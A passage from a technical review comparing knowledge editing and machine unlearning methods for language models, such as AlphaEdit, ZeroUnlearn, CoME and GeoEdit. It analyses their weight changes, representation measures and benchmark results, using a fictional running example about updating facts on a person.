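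Separate scaling could also make editing appear to change the model less than it did. At 1,000 samples, 11 of DeepSeek's 12 editing results have CKA scores of at least 0.96, and the twelfth has a score of 0. That one result sets the bottom of the scale and pushes all the others towards the top.

Some of the scores can't be separate measurements. QwQ and Mistral have the same unlearning scores for root-level and intermediate-level physics, to three decimal places. As with the accuracies, nearly all the editing scores at 10,000 samples repeat those at 1,000.

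### Rotating and shrinking

Luo and colleagues base their claim about rotation and shrinking on the weights. Any weight matrix can be factored as

$$W=U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are input directions, the columns of $U$ are output directions, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. The matrix multiplies the component of its input along each column of $V$ by the matching singular value and outputs the result along the matching column of $U$. An update can rescale the singular values, rotate the directions, or do both.

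Take a matrix with singular values 2 and 1, and compare rotating its outputs by 30 degrees with shrinking its weaker direction:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{rot}}=\begin{pmatrix}1.73&-0.50\\1.00&0.87\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{shr}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rotated matrix still has singular values 2 and 1, while the shrunken one has 2 and 0.3. Given the input $(0,1)$, the original matrix returns $(0,1)$. The rotated matrix returns $(-0.50, 0.87)$, which has the same length but a different direction. The shrunken matrix returns $(0, 0.3)$, which has the same direction but is less than a third as long. This matches the intuition that editing retrieves a different answer while unlearning weakens the old one.

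CKA would barely register either change. For inputs spread evenly in all directions, it is exactly 1 after this rotation and about 0.975 after the shrinking, because the stronger direction dominates the score.

The intuition breaks down when the edit has to change one fact and leave another alone. Suppose the input $(0,1)$ should now return $(1,0)$, while $(1,0)$ should still return $(2,0)$. The only matrix that does this is

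$$W_{\text{edit}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

whose singular values are about 2.24 and 0. This perfectly successful edit wipes out a direction completely, so a vanished singular value is no proof of unlearning.

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes weight changes in a more detailed way. It writes any update as a sum over pairs of the original directions:

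$$\Delta W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}.$$

Each coefficient $\alpha_{ij}$ gives the change in how strongly input direction $v_j$ leads to output direction $u_i$. The shrinking above has one nonzero coefficient, $\alpha_{22}=-0.7$. The edit has two, with $\alpha_{22}=-1$ removing the old output and $\alpha_{12}=1$ writing the new one. In this example, the extra coefficient distinguishes replacing a fact from removing it. But each fact in the example has its own direction. Facts in a real model share directions, which would make the coefficients much harder to read.

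Luo and colleagues found that AlphaEdit changed the singular values moderately and left $U$ and $V$ very similar to the originals, meaning that their directions barely turned. ReLearn shrank the singular values more sharply and left $U$ and $V$ less similar to the originals. By this measure, unlearning rotated the weights more than editing did, which makes it hard to describe editing as rotation and unlearning as shrinking. A safer reading is that AlphaEdit disturbed the weights less than ReLearn did.

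An attempt to remove knowledge can't explain the shrinking either, since the experimenters were training ReLearn to give the new date. AlphaEdit calculates a restricted change to a few matrices, while ReLearn fine-tunes the model, and this could explain the difference whatever the purpose of the update. Luo and colleagues also tried a second editor, MEND, and a second unlearning method, gradient ascent, but they report only accuracies for these.

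### Unlearning methods differ among themselves

If shrinking were typical of unlearning, other unlearning methods should change models similarly. Xu and colleagues tested gradient ascent on the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B. A single removal request left CKA close to 1 at every layer, but a series of 100 requests with large training steps lowered it, and further training didn't restore it.

They summarise the change in one number, the mean PCA distance. For each layer, they find the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most. They then measure how far the average activation moves along each, written $a_i$ and $b_i$ here, and average over the $L$ layers:

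$$d=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{a_i^2+b_i^2}.$$

The table shows this distance on the forget set for four unlearning methods. RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards random targets, and UnDIAL trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. AltPO penalises the old answer and rewards an alternative. PDU minimises one objective while keeping another within a limit. The learning rate sets the size of each training step.

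| Method | Learning rate $3\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.58 | 10.68 | 40.26 |
| UnDIAL | 1.40 | 8.40 | 24.70 |
| AltPO | 2.30 | 12.50 | 31.80 |
| PDU | 3.50 | 15.90 | 45.70 |

At any one learning rate, the highest distance among the methods is at most 2.5 times the lowest, while raising the learning rate tenfold multiplies the distance by 13 to 25. The distance therefore mostly reflects how hard the experimenters trained the model, more than which method they used. Even RMU, which is designed to change activations, doesn't produce an unusual distance.

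The distances aren't comparable between models either, so a selector couldn't use the same cut-off for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. After gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate, Llama 3 8B answered almost none of the forget set correctly at a distance of only 1.79, while Qwen3 14B still scored 75.2% on that set at a distance of 25.88.

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) compares methods for making code-writing models forget outdated programming functions. On all three models tested, CKA stayed close to 1 for NPO and for DPO, the preference-training technique that NPO adapts, which means the representations changed little. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, changed them substantially, and a method called RLFT changed them most. DPO and NPO also led to less forgetting. But answers and activations don't always change together. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation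 Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much information about a forgotten person or thing remained in the activations. Methods based on gradient ascent left that amount almost unchanged, while the paper's own method reduced it substantially, especially in the middle and later layers.

Designers can also choose how an unlearning method changes the weights. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) factors each unlearning step into singular directions and keeps only the strongest. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) calculates its weight change with a formula and protects a set of preserved keys with the same null-space constraint that AlphaEdit uses for editing.

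Together, these studies contradict the idea that unlearning has one characteristic internal effect. They don't test whether editing has one, and Luo and colleagues' evidence on editing comes only from AlphaEdit.

### Trying both updates on copies

All these measures require a model that has already been updated, which is another drawback for a selector. The selector could make two copies of the model, edit the fact in one, unlearn it in the other, and compare both with the original. It would then need a criterion for judging the results.

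CKA doesn't provide a target for unlearning. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared image models after unlearning with models retrained without the forgotten data, and found that successful unlearning didn't necessarily bring a model's activations closer to those of the retrained one. A high CKA score doesn't mean that an update failed, either. *One Modality to Forget Them All* trained the image-and-text model LLaVA to unlearn harmful behavior using text alone. The success rate of attacks using images fell from 86% to 1%, although CKA for the image representations was still 0.95. According to the paper, the change happened at the output layer, where text and images share a decision boundary.

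Once the selector has two updated copies, it can also test each one on who employs Ruth Halloran, who employs her former colleagues, and a sample of MMLU questions. Internal measures are worth adding only if they reveal something the answers don't.

Xu and colleagues found that after 100 requests, gradient ascent had reduced Yi-6B's forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to below 17% at all three learning rates tested. The mean PCA distance was about 10 and 12 at the two lower rates and 133 at the highest. Brief retraining on the forget set restored accuracy at the lower rates but not at the highest, so the distance predicted whether retraining could undo the damage.

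Comparing the distances on the forget set and the retain set also helps show how selective a method is. At the highest learning rate, gradient ascent produced a distance of 121 on the retain set, almost as large as on the forget set, so it damaged the model generally. A more selective version, which added a training loss on the retain set and updated only the most influential parameters, produced distances of 26 on the forget set and 8 on the retain set in one test. A selector handling the request to remove Halloran's home address could look for this kind of gap, although the selective version still lowered accuracy on the retain set by 14 percentage points.

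The time the trials take is another obstacle. At the speeds Luo and colleagues report for 1,000 samples, trying both methods would take about six hours per request on an H100 processor, nearly all of it for the edit. Using fewer samples should shorten the unlearning trial, but a trial with ten samples would miss the large changes that unlearning made between 10 and 100 samples.

Predicting an update's effects would remove the need for trials. This is easiest for an editor like ROME, because its formula can be used to calculate in advance how far the edited layer's output will shift for any other key, though not what later layers will do with that shift. Gradient-based unlearning has no equivalent formula for the result of a whole training run, so a selector would probably have to learn from a large record of past updates. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for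 Unlearning* (2026) proposes a measure of how hard something is to unlearn, based on circuits, the parts of a model that work together to produce an answer.

Even a perfect prediction would not fully determine which method to choose. If the edited copy outputs the port authority as Halloran's employer and the unlearned copy outputs no employer, both updates have worked, and which copy to keep depends only on what was requested.

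## Using editing methods to unlearn

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, argue that an editing method can also carry out unlearning. They treat unlearning as a special case of editing in which the new answer is a refusal, such as "I don't know". If they are right, a selector can use the same method for every update and only has to choose the target answer.

### A refusal as the new answer

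Li and colleagues define both tasks by what the model outputs. Let $S$ be the set of questions that the update covers. An edited model has to satisfy

$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=\begin{cases}y^{*} & \text{if } x\in S,\\ f_{\text{old}}(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $y^*$ is the new answer. The definition of unlearning has the same second line, but its first line only requires that $f_{\text{new}}(x)\neq y$, where $y$ is the old answer. A refusal meets that condition, so an editor that writes a refusal in place of $y^*$ has also unlearned the fact.

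This follows from the definition, but the definition is weak because a model could also meet it by answering "Delft" instead of "Rotterdam", or by producing gibberish. Li and colleagues prefer a refusal because a model that has unlearned something should behave like one that was never trained on it, and chat models usually decline to answer when they lack the information.

An experimenter can use AlphaEdit to make a model forget who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* by supplying the question with a refusal as the target answer, where an ordinary edit would use another author's name. AlphaEdit writes the refusal into the model as it would any other answer, without needing a retain set.

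### Results for pretrained and fine-tuned facts

Li and colleagues compared five editors with four unlearning methods, mainly on Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For facts learned in pretraining, they used TOFU's 217 questions about the real world and chose 40 for the models to forget. For facts added by fine-tuning, they trained the models on PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts, and chose 20 to forget.

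Two of the editors, GRACE and WISE, store their edits outside the original weights, GRACE in a lookup table and WISE in extra parameters. Among the unlearning methods, gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. KL minimisation also uses gradient ascent, but keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. The version of DPO in this study trains the model to answer "I don't know".

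The table shows the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's answer. The first number in each cell is for the forget set, where lower is better, and the second is for the retain set, where higher is better.

| Method | Real-world facts, Llama 2 | Real-world facts, Mistral | Contracts, Llama 2 | Contracts, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning (all questions) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
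| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| KL minimisation | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.98 | 0.08 / 0.34 |
| DPO | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| GRACE | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
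| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

GRACE erased almost nothing, while ROME made the model unusable in all four settings, and MEMIT did the same to Llama 2. To compare the remaining methods, Li and colleagues subtract the forget score from 1 and add the retain score. A perfect result is 2, and an unusable model gets about 1.

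Their conclusion that AlphaEdit and WISE outperform every unlearning baseline on pretrained facts holds for Llama 2 but not for Mistral. On Llama 2, AlphaEdit scores 1.61, WISE 1.48 and gradient difference 1.32. On Mistral, gradient difference scores 1.52, AlphaEdit 1.40 and WISE 1.08. The Llama 2 result also depends on how many facts the model has to forget. With 60 facts instead of 40, gradient difference scores slightly higher than AlphaEdit, 1.64 to 1.58. However, AlphaEdit and WISE reached these scores without a retain set, which gradient difference needs.

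*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a longer preprint of the same paper, adds results for Llama 3.1 8B. AlphaEdit had the best combined score on that model, 1.33, but its forget score was still 0.52.

On the contract facts, the best unlearning method beat the best editor on both models. Li and colleagues suggest that models may store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently, and that editors suit pretrained knowledge better. But the two datasets also differ in other ways. The contract questions are probably much more alike than the questions about authors and world facts, so their keys may overlap more. AlphaEdit also protects only facts that resemble its Wikipedia sample, and facts about invented contracts don't resemble it.

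One result in the preprint fits this second explanation. When Llama 2 had to forget 40 contract facts, AlphaEdit reduced the score on the other contract facts to 0.01, but the score on real-world facts was still 0.73. On Mistral, both scores fell to 0.02. To save computation, Li and colleagues also cut the sample of text that AlphaEdit and MEMIT use to protect other knowledge to 1,000, while Fang and colleagues used 100,000 facts. Both methods might have done less damage with the full sample.

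### Tailored refusals and merged questions

Giving an editing method a refusal as its target doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. After AlphaEdit had edited Llama 2 to give a stock refusal, the model answered the question about *Pride and Prejudice* with "204 years ago." This answer counts as successful forgetting under the word-overlap score.

Li and colleagues therefore added a step they call self-improvement. Before the edit, a language model writes a separate refusal for each question, following three examples. The refusal must mention the question's subject and not mislead, so a question about the author of *Harry Potter* gets an apology that names the book.

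Twenty people rated the resulting answers from 1 to 5. AlphaEdit's trustworthiness rating rose by 0.13 to 2.01 and its rating for relevance to the question rose by 0.23 to 2.12, both still below DPO's. WISE had the highest ratings on both, although its trustworthiness rating fell slightly, to 2.93. Tailored refusals also helped both editors on reworded questions, but WISE's forget score on the original questions got worse, rising from 0.26 to 0.46.

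The other addition, query merging, reduces the number of edits. Ordinary edits each need their own new answer, but many forgotten questions can share one refusal, so Li and colleagues join several questions into one long question and edit the model to refuse it. With 80 facts to forget, separate edits left both ROME and MEMIT with retain scores below 0.01. Merging the questions in groups of five cut the number of edits to 16 and raised the retain scores to 0.67 for ROME and 0.70 for MEMIT, with forget scores of about 0.05. When the questions were merged in groups of ten, the edits no longer worked well, and the forget scores rose to about 0.6.

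### ZeroUnlearn: moving the internal state as well

*ZeroUnlearn* also edits the model towards a neutral answer, but it adds a requirement about the model's internal state. Let $K_f$ hold the keys of the facts to forget and $M_f$ the outputs that those keys retrieve before the update. $M_n$ holds the neutral outputs that should replace them, by default the representation of the marker that ends a text. $K_0$ and $M_0$ are the keys and outputs of 100,000 samples of general knowledge. The new weight matrix $\tilde W$ should minimise

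$$\lVert M_f^{\top}\tilde W K_f\rVert^2+\lVert \tilde W K_f-M_n\rVert^2+\lVert \tilde W K_0-M_0\rVert^2 .$$

The second and third terms are for ordinary editing, which means writing the new output and leaving other outputs unchanged. The added first term is zero when the new outputs are orthogonal (at right angles) to the old ones.

The basic version makes the first term exactly zero. It multiplies the old matrix by a correction, $\tilde W = DW$, with

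$$D=P(A+W)W^{\top}\big(W(B+I)W^{\top}\big)^{-1},$$

where $A=M_nK_f^{\top}+M_0K_0^{\top}$ and $B=K_fK_f^{\top}+K_0K_0^{\top}$. Everything to the right of $P$ is a least-squares solution that sends the forgotten keys to the neutral outputs and the other keys to their old outputs, without moving far from $W$. The projection $P$ then deletes every component that lies along an old output. If the old output was $(2,0)$ and the least-squares solution gives $(0.5,1)$, the layer returns $(0,1)$.

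But $P$ acts on everything the layer outputs, so any other fact whose output lies partly along $(2,0)$ loses that part too. The paper argues that this does little harm when there are few facts to forget, because they take up only a few of the layer's many directions. In the tests on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), accuracy on neighbouring CounterFact facts dropped noticeably quite early, from 20.6% after forgetting 10 facts to 14.9% after 50 and 12.2% after 1,000.

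For larger forget sets there is a gradient variant, ZeroUnlearn-GD, which adds a change to the matrix instead of multiplying it. It minimises

$$\lVert M_f^{\top}(W+\Delta P_0)K_f\rVert^2+\lVert (W+\Delta P_0)K_f-M_n\rVert^2+\lVert \Delta P_0\rVert^2 .$$

$P_0$ protects the preserved keys just as AlphaEdit's projection does. Orthogonality to the old outputs is now only a penalty. The exact solution requires inverting a matrix with $d^2$ rows for a layer of width $d$, so the method uses gradient descent instead.

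The table shows accuracy in per cent after Llama 3.2 had to forget 1,000 facts from each dataset.

| Method | CounterFact, facts to forget | CounterFact, paraphrases | CounterFact, neighbours | ZsRE, facts to forget | ZsRE, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 22.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| ROME | 21.9 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 33.7 | 29.6 |
| MEMIT | 13.8 | 14.5 | 17.8 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
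| AlphaEdit | 1.4 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 27.7 | 28.0 |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.0 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 25.3 | 25.3 |

On CounterFact, ZeroUnlearn-GD caused the most forgetting but also did more damage to neighbouring facts than the other editors. On ZsRE, it removed only about a quarter of the correct answers. The basic version was also less effective on ZsRE. When used to unlearn 50 facts from Qwen3 4B, it lowered accuracy from 14.4% to zero on CounterFact but only from 30.6% to 25.4% on ZsRE. Both versions left the models' general fluency nearly unchanged.

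The ROME row seems more likely to reflect a setup problem than a real failure to edit. Here, 1,000 edits changed almost nothing, but ROME inserted the new answer in nearly every case when Meng and colleagues tested it, and it severely damaged the models in Li and colleagues' study.

### A changed answer or missing knowledge

A refusal may only hide the old fact from ordinary answers, and someone could still recover it from the model. GRACE, for example, uses a lookup table to intercept questions and leaves the model's own weights unchanged, so anyone with access to the model could switch the table off.

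Li and colleagues reply that a model which never saw the data would also say it doesn't know. That is a reason to want a refusal, but a model that knows the answer can produce the same refusal. They also didn't compare their edited models with one that hadn't seen the data. For PISTOL, this would only have required fine-tuning a fresh model on the 380 contract questions that weren't in the forget set.

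The preprint's tests examine little beyond the model's ordinary answers. On reworded questions about real-world facts, AlphaEdit's forget score on Llama 2 rose only from 0.08 to 0.14, while WISE's rose from 0.28 to 0.46. The human raters also judged whether each fact had been forgotten, which the preprint defines as irreversible removal, but nobody can tell whether removal is irreversible by reading an answer.

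The most informative test checks whether the tokens of the old answer are still among the model's 100 most likely next tokens. After AlphaEdit, Mistral almost never gave the right answers about the forgotten contracts, but 47% of the correct tokens were still in the top 100. After GRACE, which had not made the model forget anything, 81% were. This suggests that AlphaEdit weakened the old answers without removing them, although some of these tokens may be common words that rank highly anyway.

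*ZeroUnlearn* plots the edited layer's outputs for the forgotten facts in two dimensions, before and after the update. With the ZeroUnlearn method, the new outputs form a separate cluster from the old ones, while with AlphaEdit and MEMIT the two overlap heavily. The paper presents this separation as confirmation that the information is gone.

The plot can't confirm that, because the method was built to move these outputs away from the old ones. A consistent shift could preserve the information in a new form. The method also changes only three layers, and the old fact might still affect the answer through other layers. The paper includes no probe (a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations) for the old facts, and no test of whether brief retraining brings them back.

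Even the 0% on CounterFact is weaker evidence of forgetting than it sounds. The score is almost certainly the share of facts for which the old answer came first, so an old answer in second place would count as forgotten. The paper defines the score as the average probability of the old answer, but every CounterFact score is a multiple of 0.1%, as a share of 1,000 facts would be.

### What the selector still has to choose

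If one editor can serve both purposes, the selector still has to choose the target, and the forgetting scores don't help with that choice. With ZeroUnlearn, Llama 3.2 still gave the old answer for 0.4% of CounterFact facts when the target was the end-of-text marker, 1% when it was "I don't know." and 0.2% when it was "Hello." The selector can tell only from the requests about Ruth Halloran that the target should be a new name for her employer and a refusal for her training.

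If the requester wants her address to be unrecoverable, a refusal isn't enough. The selector could choose an update that also pushes the model's internal state away from the old one, then test whether any of the address can still be recovered. The same push could be a mistake when updating who employs her, if the old answer, Corvin, should remain available as history.

The best method can vary even when the target is the same. Li and colleagues used refusals as the target for both DPO and AlphaEdit, but AlphaEdit did much better on Llama 2's real-world facts and DPO on its contract facts. If the best method depends on whether a fact came from pretraining or fine-tuning, the selector could check the fine-tuning data for it. Shankar and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using editing methods to find where the knowledge is and unlearning methods to determine how to remove it.

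The selector also has to decide whether there is anything to unlearn. Before unlearning, Llama 3.2 gave the correct answer for only 22% of the 1,000 CounterFact facts, and its answers alone aren't enough to determine how many of the other facts it knew.

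## Forgetting the old fact before writing the new one

An update can also combine the two operations, weakening the old fact and writing the new one. When asked for Ruth Halloran's employer, the model would then be less likely to answer Corvin Marine and more likely to answer the port authority. One such method, GeoEdit, measures angles between weight changes to choose between forgetting and other treatments, so it looks a little like a selector.

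Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgetting before Learning*, argued that a model has trouble learning a fact that contradicts one it already holds. Their method, F-Learning, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the old facts and treats the resulting change in the parameters as an estimate of where those facts are. It subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of that change from the original model, then trains the result on the new facts:

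$$\theta' = \theta-\lambda\big(\mathrm{FT}(\theta,D_{\text{old}})-\theta\big),\qquad \theta^{*}=\mathrm{FT}(\theta',D_{\text{new}}),$$

where $\mathrm{FT}(\theta,D)$ stands for the parameters after fine-tuning on dataset $D$.

The benefit of F-Learning varied a lot. On CounterFact, the original LLaMA 7B reached 56.4% accuracy on the new answers with F-Learning, compared with 32.1% with plain fine-tuning. On ZsRE, the gain was 3.6 points with Llama 2 7B but only 0.2 with BLOOM 7B. Ni and colleagues warned that forgetting only makes sense if the model has learned the old fact, because otherwise the subtraction can damage normal knowledge, so they first trained their models on the old facts.

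### CoME: forgetting inside an edit

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) objected that fine-tuning overfits easily and that the gap between F-Learning's two stages can distort other knowledge. Their method, CoME (Conflict-free Model Editing), forgets the old fact and writes the new one in the same edit. It is added to an existing editor, either MEMIT or PMET. PMET is related to MEMIT but also accounts for the attention blocks.

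Like ROME, MEMIT first searches for a target $z=h+\delta$ that makes the new answer likely, where $h$ is the model's hidden state at one layer and $\delta$ is the vector added to it. CoME adjusts this target before MEMIT changes any weights.

1. It repeats the search with the old answer, which gives a second vector $\delta'$.
2. It estimates what the two vectors share. Both come from the same prompt, so Jung and colleagues assume that both also carry the general language ability needed to answer it. They add the two vectors at unit length and project $\delta'$ onto the sum $s$:

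$$s=\frac{\delta}{|\delta|}+\frac{\delta'}{|\delta'|},\qquad \delta''=\frac{\delta'\cdot s}{|s|^2}\,s.$$

3. It subtracts a small part of what remains of the old fact's vector, with $\alpha=0.1$:

$$z'=z-\alpha(\delta'-\delta'').$$

4. It keeps this change only in the 20% of entries where $\delta'-\delta''$ is largest, and leaves the other entries of $z$ as they were.

The selected entries belong to a target activation vector, although Jung and colleagues call them parameters. MEMIT or PMET then changes the weights to produce the adjusted target.

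A small example shows that the third step does more than forget. If $\delta=(1,0)$ and $\delta'=(0,2)$, then $s=(1,1)$, the shared part is $(1,1)$, and the remainder is $(-1,1)$. Subtracting a tenth of the remainder changes the edit from $(1,0)$ to $(1.1,-0.1)$, if we ignore the 20% limit. The target has moved away from the old answer and further towards the new one by the same amount. This happens whatever the two vectors are, because

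$$\delta'-\delta''=\frac{|\delta'|}{2}\left(\frac{\delta'}{|\delta'|}-\frac{\delta}{|\delta|}\right).$$

Some of CoME's gains could therefore come from writing the new fact harder.

The table gives results after 10,000 simultaneous CounterFact edits. The first two columns of figures show how often the new answer was more likely than the old one. The third shows how often the right answer for a neighbouring subject remained more likely than the new answer.

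| Model and method | New answer | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT with CoME | 99.4% | 91.1% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J, PMET | 99.5% | 92.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-J, PMET with CoME | 99.8% | 95.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 94.9% | 90.5% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT with CoME | 95.7% | 91.3% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PMET | 90.5% | 79.2% | 75.3% |
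| Llama 3.1 8B, PMET with CoME | 92.4% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

CoME helped most on paraphrases, where it raised scores by 0.8 to 4.4 points, but it lowered scores on neighbours by 0.5 to 2 points. On ZsRE, it improved accuracy on the new facts in three of the four pairings and slightly lowered it for MEMIT on Llama.

The ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, suggest that the limits on forgetting protect other facts. When Jung and colleagues dropped the 20% limit on GPT-J with MEMIT, the paraphrase score rose to 94.4% but the score for neighbours fell to 68.9%. Subtracting all of $\delta'$, including the shared part, lowered the score for neighbours to 69.6%. Removing the old fact's vector should give the same results as the plain editor, and with MEMIT it nearly did. With PMET, though, it raised the paraphrase score to 96.6%, higher than with either plain PMET or CoME, and lowered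 the score for neighbours to 65.5%, so that run must have differed in some other way.

These scores can't show that the old fact is gone, but Jung and colleagues give one example of it resurfacing. They edited Llama to give English as the language of *El Correo*, a Spanish newspaper. After editing with PMET, the model wrote "English Spanish", while with CoME added it wrote only "English". They also acknowledge that removing outdated knowledge may be undesirable when the old fact is still true of the past.

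### Two training stages and "soft forgetting"

Ngugi (2025), in *Surgical Knowledge Rewrite in Compact LLMs*, kept the two stages separate and used them to change one fact in Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The model associated PyTorch, a machine learning library, with its actual developer, Meta AI, and Ngugi wanted it to answer Google instead.

Both stages use IA³, a fine-tuning technique that leaves the original weights fixed and learns factors to multiply the activations by. Ngugi measured which parts of the model most affected the Meta AI answer, then applied IA³ to 10 modules in five layers. The first stage trained the model to reply that it wasn't sure who developed PyTorch, using 20 wordings of the question. Ngugi merged the learned factors into the weights, then trained a second set on the same 20 wordings with "Google." as the answer.

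| Method | New answer given | Old answer forgotten | Control facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning, LoRA | 0% | 100% | about 20% |
| Direct fine-tuning, IA³ | 0% | 100% | about 40% |
| Two stages, IA³ | 98.5% | 96.0% | 72.0% |

Ngugi calls the outcome of direct fine-tuning "disruption without replacement" because the model lost the old answer and never learned the new one. This is surprising, because the second stage also trains directly on "Google.", and 1,000 steps on 20 short examples should be plenty for a model to memorise one word. The old fact may have made the new one harder to learn, but a fault in the setup of the direct runs could explain the failure equally well.

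The 98.5% and 96.0% come from asking 20 paraphrases ten times each, for 200 answers in total. The same paraphrases were apparently used in training, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would respond to other wordings. If the 96.0% forget rate is the share of answers that don't mention Meta AI, then 197 answers named Google and eight named Meta AI, so at least five named both.

The control score of 72% covers 100 unrelated facts. It is much better than the scores from the direct runs, and Ngugi calls it "unprecedented localization". But unless the unedited model already missed many of these questions, changing one fact made the model lose a large share of the other 100, which would make the method hard to use even for a single edit.

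Ngugi uses "soft forgetting" to mean that the model stops retrieving the old fact by default but still holds it and can produce it under certain conditions. The evidence comes from six custom prompts. The model recalled Meta AI when the user explicitly validated that answer, and it resisted misleading prompts. If the validating prompt contained the name, the model's agreement would be weak evidence that it still held the fact. The general idea is still plausible, because IA³ only rescales activations, and anyone who had kept the merged factors could divide most of them out.

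Soft forgetting conceals the old fact, which Ngugi regards as an advantage because the update stays reversible. Soft forgetting could suit the request about Halloran's employer, but not the one about her home address.

### GeoEdit: a separate treatment for each neuron

In *GeoEdit*, Feng, Zhan and colleagues (2025) criticise F-Learning for treating all old knowledge as an obstacle to the new. Subtracting the whole old update lets forgetting spread to unrelated facts. They instead choose a treatment for each neuron (one column of a weight matrix) separately.

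It first fine-tunes two copies of the model, one on the old answers and one on the new. The changes in the parameters are called task vectors:

$$\tau_{\text{old}}=\mathrm{FT}(\theta,D_{\text{old}})-\theta,\qquad \tau_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{FT}(\theta,D_{\text{new}})-\theta.$$

For each neuron $i$, GeoEdit then measures the angle $\phi$ between the old and new vectors. It can't do this directly, because vectors with thousands of entries are nearly always close to perpendicular. Two random vectors of 4,096 entries, the size in LLaMA 7B, typically form an angle within a degree or so of 90°. GeoEdit therefore trains an auto-encoder, a small network that compresses each vector to 512 numbers and reconstructs it. It then uses t-SNE, a technique for drawing maps of complex data, to place the compressed vectors in two dimensions. If $\hat h$ is a vector's position on the map, the angle is

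$$\phi=\arccos\frac{\hat h^{i}_{\text{old}}\cdot\hat h^{i}_{\text{new}}}{|\hat h^{i}_{\text{old}}|\,|\hat h^{i}_{\text{new}}|}.$$

The map supplies only the angle. GeoEdit applies its rule to the original task vectors:

$$\tau^{i}_{\text{edit}}=\begin{cases}\alpha^{i}\tau^{i}_{\text{old}}+\beta^{i}\tau^{i}_{\text{new}} & \phi<85^\circ\\[2pt] 0 & 85^\circ\le\phi\le95^\circ\\[2pt] -\alpha^{i}\tau^{i}_{\text{old}}+\beta^{i}\tau^{i}_{\text{new}} & \phi>95^\circ.\end{cases}$$

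The weights $\alpha^i$ and $\beta^i$ lie between 0 and 1 and reflect how important the neuron was in learning the old and new answers. GeoEdit scores each parameter $w$ by $|w\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}|$, the absolute value of the parameter times the gradient of the training loss. It then averages these scores over the neuron, smooths them over training steps and rescales them.

The reasoning behind the middle case is that a change perpendicular to the old fact's direction probably has little to do with the fact and would mostly disturb general knowledge. Old and new knowledge can support each other when their directions are similar, but the old fact interferes with the new one when they are opposed.

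To see the rule at work, suppose a neuron has only two parameters, so that no map is needed. Let $\tau_{\text{old}}=(2,0)$, $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=1$.

| New update | Angle | Treatment | Change applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 45° | Merge | $0.3(2,0)+(1,1)=(1.6,1)$ |
| $(0.1,2)$ | 87° | Leave alone | $(0,0)$ |
| $(-1,1)$ | 135° | Forget and rewrite | $-0.3(2,0)+(-1,1)=(-1.6,1)$ |

In the first row, the neuron moves further in the old direction than it would from training on the new answer alone. In the second, it doesn't move, even though the new update is the largest of the three. In the third, it moves further away from the old direction. Feng and colleagues call this last treatment "forget-then-learn", but the formula forgets and learns at once, whereas F-Learning trains on the new facts after the subtraction.

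### Results and ablations

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. Feng and colleagues, like Ni and colleagues, had trained the model on the old facts beforehand.

| Method | ZsRE, new answer | ZsRE, paraphrases | ZsRE, other facts | CounterFact, new answer | CounterFact, paraphrases | CounterFact, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 81.0% | 74.7% | 70.5% | 66.0% | 44.1% | 28.3% |
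| F-Learning | 84.7% | 81.5% | 70.9% | 69.5% | 45.6% | 28.4% |
| GeoEdit | 85.2% | 82.4% | 75.7% | 68.3% | 46.5% | 37.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 87.9% | 81.5% | 77.1% | 71.8% | 48.4% | 36.1% |
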